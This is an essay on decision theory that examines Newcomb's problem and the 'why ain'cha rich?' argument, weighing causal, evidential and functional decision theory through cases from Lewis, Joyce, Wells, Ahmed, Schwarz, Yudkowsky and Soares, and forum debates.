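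The rule of attribution that favors two-boxing also favors binding oneself to one-box. Before the prediction, the agent can still affect whether the million will be in the box. If the predictor is also 90% accurate for people who have bound themselves, binding is worth $900,000 on average and remaining a two-boxer is worth $101,000, so binding causally contributes $799,000. Once the prediction has been made, leaving the transparent box behind contributes −$1,000. An agent who can bind herself should accept that loss in return for the much larger gain.

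A commenter on *Why one-box?* offered a version in which the agent submits a computer program that will choose the boxes for her. The commenter pointed out that this version needs no Omega, because running the program is enough to predict its choice. The commenter found it much more obvious that the agent should submit a program that takes one box than that she should take one box herself. PhilosophyStudent replied that two-boxers agree, but would still call the program's later act irrational. Another commenter, Creutzer, objected that nobody can submit one program and run another. PhilosophyStudent accepted this and said that the two-boxer would submit the one-boxing program anyway, and would regard the later act as an unfortunate side effect that the million more than makes up for.

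Schwarz's account of binding lets the two-boxer describe her future self more simply, as an automaton that makes no decision, which leaves no irrational decision to regret. This description works well for an agent who locks the transparent box and throws away the key, but less well for one who changes her character so that she will sincerely deliberate and then take one box. Her later self does seem to make a decision, and a causal decision theorist will have to agree with PhilosophyStudent that she did well to become someone who chooses badly.

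The two-boxer can also wish she had been the one-boxing type all along, as Joyce's Rachel does, since that type gets the million. But she cannot change the past, and her advice about commitment applies only to predictions not yet made. Yudkowsky illustrated this limit in the comments on *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*. Suppose that at 7 p.m. a follower of CDT can rewrite how she makes decisions. She will become an agent who takes one box if Omega examined her after 7 p.m., but both if Omega examined her at 6:59. Yudkowsky considers this a sign that CDT is mistaken, because its followers would replace it as soon as they could, on a problem he regards as fair. A causal decision theorist can reply that the odd-looking cutoff follows from what she can affect, since rewriting herself at 7 p.m. can influence a later examination but not an earlier one.

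### The color-and-number game

To pjeby, these concessions amounted to a contradiction, because the two-boxer claims both that she ought to two-box and that she ought not to be the sort of person who two-boxes. PhilosophyStudent answered with a game in which the player chooses a color and may then choose a number from 1 to 4. Red pays nothing, but she then chooses a number and gets that many dollars. Blue pays $5, but her number is fixed at 1.

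PhilosophyStudent wrote that the best number is 1 and the best color is blue. The first part is a slip, because a higher number pays more and the best number is therefore 4. With that corrected, the best the player can do after each color is:

Red, then 4: $0 + $4 = $4

Blue, then 1: $5 + $1 = $6

The player's best plan is to pick blue, even though this leaves her with the worst number, 1. 4 can be the best number even though she should pick the color that prevents her from choosing it. Picking blue corresponds to adopting a one-boxing program, and being left with 1 corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. The best program and the best act can differ because adopting a program has effects that the act does not.

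The game answers the charge of contradiction, but it does not show that two-boxing is right. One-boxers and two-boxers would play it the same way. A player who has picked blue has no number left to choose, so she never faces the situation the two sides disagree about, in which the prediction has been made and she can still take both boxes. A one-boxer can also say that the game's rules separate the two choices, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem makes only one.

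### Whether the quarrel is verbal

Another objection to this reply is that if both sides agree about who gets the money, and differ only over whether to call two-boxing "the winning decision", they may be arguing about words. In the comments on *Why one-box?*, pjeby challenged PhilosophyStudent to restate the two-boxer's position without the word "optimal", arguing that the two sides make the same predictions about what will happen and so can only be disagreeing about the definition of a word.

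Part of the dispute is verbal. In the phrase "winning decision", PhilosophyStudent takes a word for how much an agent ends up with and uses it for how much an act adds, which one-boxers understandably hear as a redefinition. A two-boxer could drop the phrase without changing her position. She could say that one-boxers win and that two-boxing would still get any of them $1,000 more, which is all the fourth claim means.

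But pjeby's test for a verbal dispute is too broad, because people who agree on every prediction can still disagree about what to do. A better test is to take away the contested words and see whether any disagreement is left. If a one-boxer and a two-boxer couldn't use the words "winning", "rational" and "optimal", one would still take both boxes and the other would still leave the $1,000 behind. Each would also tell a friend in the same position to choose as she did. The commenter Qiaochu_Yuan made this point to PhilosophyStudent, saying that the debate is about more than semantics insofar as two-boxers think that a person who actually faced the problem should take both boxes.

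In the comments on *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, PhilosophyStudent proposed a different reconciliation, in which two-boxers may be asking which decision is best while Less Wrong asks which type of agent, or which theory, is best. Less Wrong should then accuse philosophers of playing the wrong game, not of playing it badly. Yudkowsky disagreed. He said that his own theory ranks decisions, just as CDT does, and that one-boxing is the rational decision and not merely the output of a good program. His refusal makes sense, because even if the person in front of the boxes finds both questions interesting, she can act on only one answer and has to decide which.

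A one-boxer can therefore accept every figure in the accounts and still ask why an agent should choose by what is credited to her decision when the million is credited to her type. PhilosophyStudent answered that the agent controls her decision but not what type she was when Omega examined her. Qiaochu_Yuan objected that two-boxers who reason this way lose their daughters in the version of the problem where a daughter's life is at stake, and that an argument leading to a conclusion we know is wrong must contain a mistake, even if we can't find it. PhilosophyStudent replied that the daughters die because of the type Omega detected, and that it is not clearly irrational for a parent to use the only influence she has left.

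## The reply that one-boxers were offered more

Academic defenders of CDT had an answer to the "why ain'cha rich?" argument decades before the forum debates. The answer depends only on what each player could have had, so it needs no rule for dividing credit between a person's type and her decision. A one-boxer who finds the million was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty was choosing between nothing and $1,000. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies on behalf of two-boxers that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because when they chose, "there were no millions to be had."

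If the predictor is right 90% of the time, this isn't true of every two-boxer, since one in ten does find the million. But it is true of most, and the averages support Lewis's point:

| | Most they could have taken, on average | What they took, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $901,000 | $900,000 |
| Two-boxers | $101,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxers had $800,000 more within reach and left $1,000 of it behind. Two-boxers took everything they could.

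Gibbard and Harper concluded from this that if someone very good at predicting behavior "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded." Lewis agreed, but preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the money is put in place before the choice, based on a prediction. The word "reward" suggests that the irrational act brings in the money, and if it did, CDT would recommend the act.

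A one-boxer can accept what the table shows, which is that she had a better offer than the two-boxer and would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes. But she cannot accept Lewis's further claim that taking one box was irrational. Lewis makes the claims about payoffs and rationality together, but each needs its own defense.

### What Rachel envies

James Joyce's dialogue between Rachel and Irene applies this reply to the feeling that two-boxers must regret their choice. In his version, a psychologist puts $1,000,000 in the account of anyone he expects to refuse an offer of $1,000. Rachel took the $1,000 and Irene refused it. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Rachel explains that she knew she was the type who takes the money, and that the psychologist knew it too. It was therefore reasonable for her to think that the million was not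 in her account and that $1,000 was the most she could get.

So Rachel can wish she were the refusing type without conceding that refusing was smart, because she is, in Joyce's words, "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice."

Yudkowsky's principle is that you shouldn't envy another person's mere choice. We can check whether Rachel breaks it by letting her swap one thing at a time with Irene.

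| | Rachel refuses the $1,000 | Rachel takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| With her own empty account | $0 | $1,000 |
| With Irene's full account | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Rachel starts in the top right. She would lose $1,000 by swapping only her choice for Irene's, but gain $1,000,000 by swapping only her account. So she envies Irene's account, and Joyce has answered the principle if a "mere choice" means an act considered apart from everything that came before it.

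Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks Rachel wishes only that she were disposed to choose differently. She can agree, and add that she would accept the $1,000 loss that comes with that disposition. Similarly, someone may envy a friend's salary, and be willing to do the friend's dull job to get it, without thinking that dullness is good in a job. Yudkowsky's advice to "just do the act you envy" doesn't help Rachel either, because refusing the $1,000 now would bring her the loss that comes with Irene's disposition but not the million.

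Joyce's answer works less well for someone who hasn't made up her mind. Rachel knew what type she was, so she can say that the million was never there for her. An undecided person doesn't yet know what type she is. She can say that refusing would cost her $1,000 whatever is in the account, but she can't yet say that $1,000 is the most she can get.

### Transparent boxes

Defenders of the reply support it with cases in which almost everyone agrees that the richer person chose badly. Gallow uses one he credits to Gibbard and Harper. Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer, once played a version of the game in which both boxes were transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the left box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. Erica and Chloe each saw an empty left box. Another player, Fred, saw $1,000,000 in his and took only that box, leaving behind the $1,000 he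 could see in the other.

Erica agrees with Chloe that Fred made a mistake. But Fred left with $1,000,000, and Erica could have taken at most $1,000. If Erica's wealth in the ordinary game is evidence that she chose rationally there, Chloe asks, why isn't Fred's wealth evidence that he chose rationally here?

EDT gives Erica no way to approve of what Fred did. Once a player can see what is in the boxes, her choice gives her no further evidence about their contents. EDT values taking only the left box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,001,000 if the left box is full, and at nothing and $1,000 if it is empty, so it recommends taking both either way. The case therefore challenges followers of EDT but not Yudkowsky, whose later theory approves of Fred's choice.

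### Blue eyes and brain scans

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, describes a case in which the million has nothing to do with how anyone chooses. In Bluecomb, the boxes are the usual ones, but a reliable observer has put the million in the opaque box only for people judged to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, and Green, who has green eyes, face the problem every month with no memory of earlier rounds. Blue takes one box and Green takes both. Blue makes $1,000,000 each month and Green makes $1,000, except in rare months when the observer misjudges their eyes.

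Blue is irrational despite being rich, since he could have had another $1,000 each month, and Green is rational despite being poor. EDT implies the same, because someone who knows her own eye color learns nothing about the opaque box from her choice.

Wells uses Bluecomb to examine what kind of argument "why ain'cha rich?" is. One could argue that an act is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return, and that one-boxing has the higher return. But the expected return in that argument is the evidential expected utility, $900,000 against $101,000, so the first premise is just EDT. Wells thinks critics of CDT do better to present the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a claim because it would best explain something we observe:

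1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer on average than people who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation of this is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. So EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.

Someone could make the same argument about Bluecomb. Suppose that people who take one box there tend to have blue eyes, and call a theory that recommends one-boxing in Bluecomb the insane theory. Its followers are richer on average than people who take both boxes because more of them have blue eyes, and the observer gives people with blue eyes a chance at $1,000,000. Nobody would say they are richer because the theory gives good advice.

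Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from a brain scan and fills the box for anyone whose brain has a neural property, E. One-boxers tend to have E and two-boxers tend to lack it. So one-boxers are richer because people with E usually get a chance at the million and people without it usually don't.

Wells thinks wealth can sometimes be a sign of good choices. In another of his cases, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and the player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Watson takes it for free and gains $1,000 a month on average. Dudley pays and loses $2,000 a month on average. They get the check equally often, so the best explanation of the gap is that Dudley chooses badly. Wells argues that we can infer rationality from wealth only when people had equal opportunities, which the coin ensures but the predictor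 doesn't.

A one-boxer can object that E is not much like eye color. Blue knows his eye color before he chooses, but a player in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether she has E. If she did, taking both boxes would be the right choice under EDT, as it is in Bluecomb. The link between blue eyes and one-boxing is also an accident that Wells builds into the example, whereas the predictor uses E because it is a sign of how people will choose. The one-boxers' opportunities are therefore more closely tied to how they decide than Blue's are to how he decides.

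Both differences are real, but neither justifies the inference. The explanation of the gap includes how people were going to choose, what the predictor foresaw and what it decided to pay for. It doesn't need the claim that one-boxing is rational, because a predictor with the same policy would have filled the same boxes even if one-boxing were irrational. The objection does leave room for another argument. Someone who doesn't know whether she has E can still think that she should choose the act that makes the million more likely, given her evidence. Wells would reply that this assumes EDT. It does, but a person can accept EDT without inferring it from anyone's wealth.

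### When two people face the same choice

Arif Ahmed replied on behalf of EDT in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), and Gallow has Erica give his reply. On this view, we should compare two people's fortunes only if they face the same choice, which requires the same options, evidence, credences and desires. Fred saw a full box and Erica saw an empty one, so they had different evidence and we shouldn't compare their winnings. But when the box was opaque, Erica and Chloe knew the same things about it and wanted the same thing. Erica therefore thinks that their average winnings show who chose better. The same test rules out comparing Blue and Green in Bluecomb, since they know that their eyes differ.

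So Ahmed can accept the causal decision theorist's verdict on both supporting cases and still make the original argument. He also grants that two-boxing gets the agent more, whatever the opaque box contains. Schwarz reports in *Why ain'cha rich?* that Ahmed thinks this "looks beside the point." In Ahmed's view, causal decision theorists "just intuit" that what would have happened if someone had acted otherwise matters to rational choice, and they keep this intuition even though people who ignore it consistently do better.

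Schwarz, a two-boxer, answers that practical rationality is about making the best of one's circumstances. He imagines giving a dinner at which followers of CDT choose from a five-star menu and followers of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT followers eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT. He concludes that two people face the same choice only if everything relevant outside their control is the same, including the contents of the opaque box. Among people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, two-boxers come out $1,000 ahead. Ahmed instead compares people who have the same information, and on that comparison one-boxers come out $799,000 ahead.

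Ahmed's test also gives the right result for the dinner, because the guests can see their menus. It differs from Schwarz's only when people don't know that their situations differ, as in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz admits that he has no argument for his test that an opponent would have to accept, and he thinks Ahmed has no such argument either.

Weatherson raises a different difficulty, that Erica and Chloe may fail Ahmed's own test. A committed two-boxer expects to take both boxes, so she thinks the opaque box is probably empty. A committed one-boxer thinks hers is probably full. Their credences about the contents therefore differ, and if the credences must match, we can't compare the two players. Weatherson brings this up because Ahmed made a similar complaint about another problem of Wells's, in which followers of EDT end up poorer.

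Ahmed could require only that the players agree on how likely the million is given each act, which Erica and Chloe do. Or he could compare them before either has any idea what she will do. Either amendment would make the comparison fair by his standards. But under the first, only the probabilities EDT uses have to match, and a causal decision theorist would want to know why the others don't count.

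### Whether two-boxers had the opportunity

Ahmed later attacked a different part of the reply. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) calls the reply the "opportunity defence" and asks whether two-boxers lacked an opportunity to get the million. His argument uses a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will, in which a person acts on his own although he could not have done anything else.

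Ahmed starts from a version in which Jones is voting in the 2008 presidential election. A neurosurgeon named Black has secretly implanted a chip in Jones. The chip monitors his brain for a neural pattern that must occur before he can choose to vote for McCain. If the pattern occurred, Black would immediately make Jones choose Obama. It never occurs, so Black does nothing and Jones votes for Obama, as he had always intended. Defenders of such examples typically claim that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

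Ahmed then changes what Black would do. If the chip detected the pattern, Black would leave Jones alone and reprogram the voting machine so that both buttons recorded a vote for Obama. Jones can now press the McCain button. But Ahmed argues that if Black denied Jones the opportunity to vote for McCain in the first version, he also denies it here.

Finally, Ahmed replaces the votes with money. The Obama button pays $1,000 and the McCain button pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern, Black adds $1,000,000 to whatever Jones gets, whichever button he presses. Jones knows all this. The pattern does not occur, and he presses the Obama button and gets $1,000. This is a Newcomb problem, in which pressing the McCain button corresponds to one-boxing. Ahmed argues as follows:

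1. Jones had an opportunity to press the McCain button.
2. He had no opportunity to press it without getting $1,000,000, because Black had arranged things so that this could never happen.
3. So he had an opportunity to get $1,000,000.

If that is right, Jones can't explain his poverty by saying that he never had the chance to be rich.

A causal decision theorist will reject the second step. The pattern had not occurred, so the machine was running normally, and if Jones had pressed the McCain button he would have got nothing. Ahmed answers that the theorist must then say that Jones had an opportunity to vote for McCain in the original example, which defenders of Frankfurt's examples typically deny. Ahmed does not argue that these defenders are right. He concludes only that nobody can accept both their view of Jones the voter and the opportunity defense.

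She may accept that consequence, or she could give up the word "opportunity" and say only that nothing a typical two-boxer could have done would have made her a millionaire. Lewis's explanation of the dispute fits the second option. He writes that one-boxers are convinced by the conditional "if I take one box I will be a millionaire." Two-boxers are convinced by what would have happened if they had taken one box, holding the past fixed, including the forecast. Ahmed's second step is plausible if we imagine Jones pressing the other button and adjust the past to fit, so that the pattern did occur, but it is false if we hold the past fixed.

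### Lewis's proof

Lewis asks whether one-boxers, too, should accept Gibbard and Harper's moral. He concludes, with regret, that the argument for this fails when he tests it by imagining a predictor who rewards two-boxers instead. The argument is that a good enough predictor could pay people for lacking rationality, whatever rationality is. On that argument, one-boxers should agree that their wealth proves nothing, since a predictor could also reward what they consider irrational.

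The new predictor announces that he will leave $1,000,000 if he foresees that the player will choose the act that is irrational according to EDT, and nothing if neither act is. He is as reliable as before, and the player believes him. Lewis proves that such a problem is impossible.

Let *a* be the player's credence that the million is there given that she takes one box, and *b* her credence that it is there given that she takes both. The evidential formula values one-boxing at *a* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at *b* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so EDT prefers one-boxing when *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.001.

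**In Case 1, *a* is less than *b* + 0.001.** Under EDT, one-boxing is then irrational, so the predictor leaves the million for people he expects to take one box. That puts *a* close to 1 and *b* close to 0, so *a* is greater than *b* + 0.001.

**Case 2: *a* equals *b* + 0.001.** Under EDT, the two acts are equally good and neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. Then *a* and *b* are both 0, which contradicts the assumption that they differ by 0.001.

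**Case 3: *a* is greater than *b* + 0.001.** Two-boxing is irrational according to EDT, so the predictor leaves the million for people he expects to take both boxes. Then *a* is close to 0 and *b* is close to 1, so *a* is less than *b* + 0.001.

These cases cover every possibility, and each leads to a contradiction. This holds even if the predictor is only 90% accurate, since Case 1 would then require 0.9 to be less than 0.101, and Case 3 would require 0.1 to be greater than 0.901.

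When the predictor convincingly announces that he pre-rewards an act, he makes the act good news, and EDT recommends acts that are good news. He therefore cannot convincingly announce that he pre-rewards an act that is irrational by EDT's standard, because the announcement would make the act rational by that standard. The announcement does not change CDT's advice, since CDT assigns the million the same probability for both acts. The predictor can therefore announce that he pre-rewards an act that is irrational by CDT's standard, as he does in Newcomb's problem.

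Lewis allows one exception, for surprise. A predictor could secretly leave the million for two-boxers, and followers of EDT who took one box would then lose out. But two-boxers in Newcomb's problem do not claim to have been surprised, since they knew what to expect.

Lewis also answers an objection raised in discussion. Suppose a follower of EDT is certain that she will do whatever EDT recommends. She reasons that the new predictor has almost certainly left her nothing, so she may as well take both boxes for the $1,000. This would be Case 1, and the contradiction seems to disappear. If she gives no credence to taking one box, *a* has no value, because a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero. Lewis replies that someone still deliberating is not yet certain what she will do, and that once she is certain, she has no decision left for EDT to assess. Her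 uncertainty must come from something she doesn't know about herself, most likely which standard of rationality she will follow. So she can't be certain that she will do what EDT recommends.

Lewis calls the result a "standoff." Two-boxers can consistently go on denying that the one-boxers' wealth proves anything, and one-boxers can consistently go on disagreeing. The proof removes one way of persuading one-boxers, since a two-boxer can't tell a follower of EDT that she might one day find herself in the same position, but it doesn't count against two-boxing. One-boxers never denied that they had better offers, so that claim still stands.

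### The poor one-boxers

In his blog post *Poor one-boxers*, Schwarz nevertheless tried to put one-boxers in the two-boxers' position. A pensioner cares only about how much money he can spend today. Each morning he gets an ordinary payment, which is $1,000 if he took both boxes the day before and $100 if he took one. A psychologist then studies his brain and sets out two boxes. The transparent box holds $10. The opaque box holds $100 if the psychologist expects him to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. These predictions are about 99% accurate.

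The pensioner already has today's ordinary payment when he chooses, and he doesn't care how his choice will affect tomorrow's, so he faces a small Newcomb problem. EDT values one-boxing at $99 and two-boxing at $11, so it recommends one-boxing. CDT recommends two-boxing, for the extra $10. The results over many days are as follows.

| | Ordinary payment | Average from the boxes | Average per day |
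|---|---|---|---|
| Follows EDT | $100 | $99 | $199 |
| Follows CDT | $1,000 | $11 | $1,011 |

Two-boxers can now ask the one-boxers why they aren't rich. Schwarz says this taunt would be unfair, because two-boxers take the second box for the $10 and the larger payment just happens to follow. But he finds it quite similar to the taunt two-boxers face. So that no one's choices affect their own later income, he also describes an endless line of copies of the agent, each caring only about its own money. Each copy's choice sets the ordinary payment of the next.

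Schwarz claims only that his story "seems to come close" to what Lewis thought impossible. The story is not a counterexample to the proof, which concerns a player who expects, as she chooses, that the act that is irrational according to EDT will be the pre-rewarded one. The pensioner has no such expectation. He already has his $100 or $1,000 in hand, and he learns nothing about it from today's choice. The ordinary payment isn't a pre-reward either, since yesterday's choice caused it.

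Ahmed could also use his own test to dismiss the case. A pensioner holding $100 and a pensioner holding $1,000 have different evidence, so they face different choices, just as Fred and Erica did. Among pensioners with the same ordinary payment, those who take one box average $88 more that day. Schwarz does establish that followers of EDT can be regularly and foreseeably poorer than followers of CDT without choosing badly by EDT's own standard. A one-boxer who argues simply that the richer group must be choosing better would have to tell the pensioner to take both boxes, even though the pensioner should take one according to EDT.

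## Other ways to credit a decision: by evidence, by algorithm, by policy

The two-boxer gives the decision to one-box no credit for the million, because that decision didn't put the money in the box. Some of her opponents credit a decision with everything it is evidence for, and some with everything that depends on how the agent reasons. Others evaluate whole ways of deciding instead of single decisions. All three approaches can favor one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but they favor different choices in some other problems.

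### Crediting an act with what it is evidence for

Under EDT, an act gets credit for whatever it is good evidence for. A two-boxer compares both acts in the same state, but a follower of EDT subtracts the evidential expected utility of two-boxing from that of one-boxing, so one-boxing is credited with $900,000 − $101,000 = $799,000.

The trouble with this rule is that an act can be evidence for things that have nothing to do with how anyone chooses. In the smoking lesion problem, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) takes from Brian Skyrms, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them lung cancer. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, abstaining has an expected value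 of $990,000 under EDT, and smoking $11,000. An agent who follows EDT would therefore give up something she enjoys for nothing, like the man in Nozick's example who gives up the academic life.

Followers of EDT answer with the tickle defense. The lesion works by making people want to smoke, and the agent can notice whether she wants to. Once she has taken her desire into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about her health. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this answer works here. They also think the problem is confused, since nobody in a population of EDT followers would smoke and there would be no correlation.

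They prefer a blackmail case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumor that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who never lies finds out whether the rumor is true. The predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay on receiving it, or has termites and won't pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying is proof that the house is sound, so EDT recommends paying. Suppose that 10% of houses have termites:

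| | House is sound (90%) | House has termites (10%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays if asked | Letter arrives, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $100,900 |
| Refuses if asked | No letter, loses nothing | Letter arrives, loses $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

People who pay have termites just as often as people who refuse, and are $900 poorer on average. But a follower of EDT can point out that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Payers are richer if we compare only people with the same evidence, as Ahmed thinks we should, but poorer if we compare everyone.

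### Crediting an act with what depends on the algorithm

Yudkowsky and Soares want to credit one-boxing with the million without also crediting abstinence with good health. Their functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs and goals and selects an act. The agent should choose the output that would be best, taking into account everything that depends on it.

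This kind of dependence doesn't require the agent to cause anything. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 when people enter 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation *subjunctive dependence*. It doesn't hold between the colors of two calculators that both happen to be pink, because if one had been green the other would still have been pink.

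They argue that a good predictor is like the other calculator. Its model of how the agent reasons gives the same answer she does unless the predictor has made a mistake. When a follower of FDT considers taking both boxes, she imagines her function producing that answer in the predictor's model as well as in her own head, which would probably leave the opaque box empty. She arrives at the same figures as a follower of EDT, $900,000 and $101,000. But a lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so she holds the risk of cancer fixed and smokes.

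To support the distinction, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a follower of CDT two binding commitments in advance, one to take one box and the other to give up smoking. She would accept the first, as two-boxers generally do, but refuse the second because it would not affect the lesion. So she too treats predictors and lesions differently. She can agree but add that the difference disappears once the prediction has been made.

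FDT's defenders also deny that dominance is a neutral argument for two-boxing. In their view, changing the act while keeping the prediction fixed is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They would instead keep the match between prediction and act fixed, in which case switching to two boxes makes the agent worse off. They are right that someone who rejects the causal comparison, which keeps the prediction fixed, has no reason to accept a dominance argument that relies on it. But the comparison makes sense. We can ask what a shopkeeper would lose if her calculator showed the wrong total, and we answer by keeping the true total fixed.

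FDT's main weakness is that its central idea has no general definition. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so if the agent's decision function outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "both boxes" means supposing something impossible. She then has to work out what else would be different, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. Their formula requires a diagram of what depends on what, and they have no general method for drawing one. They take some comfort from the fact that mathematicians reason easily about unproved conjectures, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction.

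Without such a method, it can be unclear which outcomes to credit to a decision. Wells's predictor is a hard case. It predicts choices reliably, as a predictor with a model would, but it only scans brains for a marker, the property E, much as a doctor might check for a lesion. Whether one-boxing gets credit for the million under FDT depends on how we draw the diagram.

### Whether a decision can be judged apart from its algorithm

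The main objection to the two-boxer's accounts also rests on the idea behind FDT. A decision results from the agent's way of deciding, and Omega fills the box according to that way of deciding. One commenter on *Why one-box?* therefore called it "simply incoherent" to assess the decision in isolation. Two-boxers imagine the agent taking both boxes after Omega has correctly foreseen that she will take one, and another commenter complained that this means they think decisions can "just fall out of the sky uncaused".

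PhilosophyStudent answered that a two-boxer doesn't have to deny that decisions have causes. To find the effects of something, we imagine changing it while leaving its causes alone. A doctor who wants to know what a fever is doing to a patient asks what would happen if the fever came down and the infection remained, and she can ask this while accepting that the infection caused the fever.

Another commenter made the same complaint against one-boxers, asking whether they think that algorithms fall out of the sky. An agent's way of deciding also has causes, such as her genes and her upbringing. If we could not judge a decision separately because it has causes, we could not judge an algorithm separately either, and the credit for the million would pass back to her parents. One-boxers therefore need a reason to trace the credit back to the algorithm and no further.

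Two-boxers evaluate only the decision because they think nothing else relevant is still under the agent's control. One-boxers reply that she can't control her decision without controlling what her algorithm outputs. A two-boxer can accept this and still say that she controls what the algorithm outputs in her own head this afternoon, but not what it output in Omega's model last week. Under FDT, she should choose as if she determined both outputs, and she wants an argument for that beyond the claim that a decision and its algorithm are inseparable.

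One commenter objected to crediting the agent's type instead. Suppose players choose by pressing buttons, some have muscle spasms that make them press the wrong one, and Omega foresees the spasms. A convinced two-boxer whose hand is going to slip will get the million, so Omega must be rewarding what people do and not how they think. This is a good reason not to describe the million as a reward for one-boxers' beliefs. But PhilosophyStudent defined an agent's type as whatever Omega bases its prediction on, which here includes the tendency to spasm. The example doesn't support FDT either, since a spasm isn't the output of anyone's decision function.

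Some commenters thought that CDT itself might favor one-boxing. If Omega predicts by simulating the agent, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation, and a simulated agent's choice causes Omega to fill the box or leave it empty. Let *s* be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose she cares only about what the real player receives. One-boxing then gains $1,000,000 with probability *s* and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − *s*, so CDT recommends it if *s* is more than about 0.001. PhilosophyStudent expected two-boxers to disagree about such cases. The argument applies only if the predictor runs simulations so detailed that the agent can't rule out being one.

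### Three theories in three problems

The table shows what each theory recommends in Newcomb's problem, its transparent-box version, and Bluecomb, where the million goes to people with blue eyes. The player can see the million in the transparent version and knows her own eye color in Bluecomb.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| Transparent boxes, million in view | Two-box | Two-box | One-box |
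| Bluecomb | Two-box | Two-box | Two-box |

CDT recommends two-boxing in every case, because taking both boxes always adds $1,000. The charge that its followers end up poor is based on the top row.

EDT switches to recommending two-boxing once the player can see the million, as in Fred's case. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of EDT would therefore pay for a blindfold, and they find it alarming that an agent should expect to be worse off for learning more. EDT's recommendation in Bluecomb also depends on what the player knows. If she didn't know her eye color, and one-boxers tended to have blue eyes, one-boxing would be evidence that the million was there. EDT would then recommend leaving the $1,000 behind until she learned her eye color.

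Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of the lesion implies two-boxing in Bluecomb, though they do not discuss that case. Eye color doesn't depend on what anyone's decision function outputs, so the million doesn't either.

FDT's advice in the transparent version is the hardest entry to accept. The player can see $1,000,000, and nothing she does will make it disappear. She nevertheless asks what her function should output when she sees a full box, knowing that the predictor has already asked the same question. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about what she would do on seeing the million, and that she would take both boxes if she found no million:

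One-boxing on seeing the million: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100

Two-boxing on seeing the million: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So she leaves the $1,000. Critics will object that these sums give weight to the possibility that the box is empty, even though she can see that it is full.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the advice with a problem of Derek Parfit's. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a follower of CDT or EDT has no reason to pay, so she can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves her behind. A follower of FDT would pay, so she can promise honestly and the driver takes her to the city. Many people think paying is rational, yet the problem has the same structure as the transparent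 version, with the agent's life in place of the million.

A causal decision theorist can reply that most people feel they owe the driver something. If the agent cares about keeping her word, CDT counts that as a reason to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the case's moral overtones, and they give another case without them. A blackmailer has a program that will cost the agent $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000, and he runs it only after predicting that she will pay. If he mistakenly targets 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000. FDT therefore tells an agent who has already received the demand to refuse and lose $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because it is advantageous to be the kind of agent who refuses.

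### Crediting a theory with how its followers do

That defense assesses a way of deciding and credits the refusal for following from it. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, explicitly bases a method on this kind of assessment. He compares decision theorists to researchers testing a drug, who vary the treatment, control for everything else and see how patients fare. In a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem, we have to choose what to vary. If we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, two-boxing leaves a player $1,000 richer. If we vary the theory she follows before the predictor examines her, theories that recommend one-boxing leave her much richer. Both are causal effects, so Greene thinks one-boxers can accept the causal theorist's interest in causes and disagree only about whether to test acts or theories.

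By this standard, EDT isn't good enough. Its followers get rich in Newcomb's problem, but Greene argues that their success does not generalize. When the boxes are transparent, they take both, as followers of CDT do, and both groups tend to end up poor. Followers of a theory that recommends one-boxing there too could ask both groups why they aren't rich. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if it is meant to make its followers successful across such problems, rather than to defend a particular formula for expected utility.

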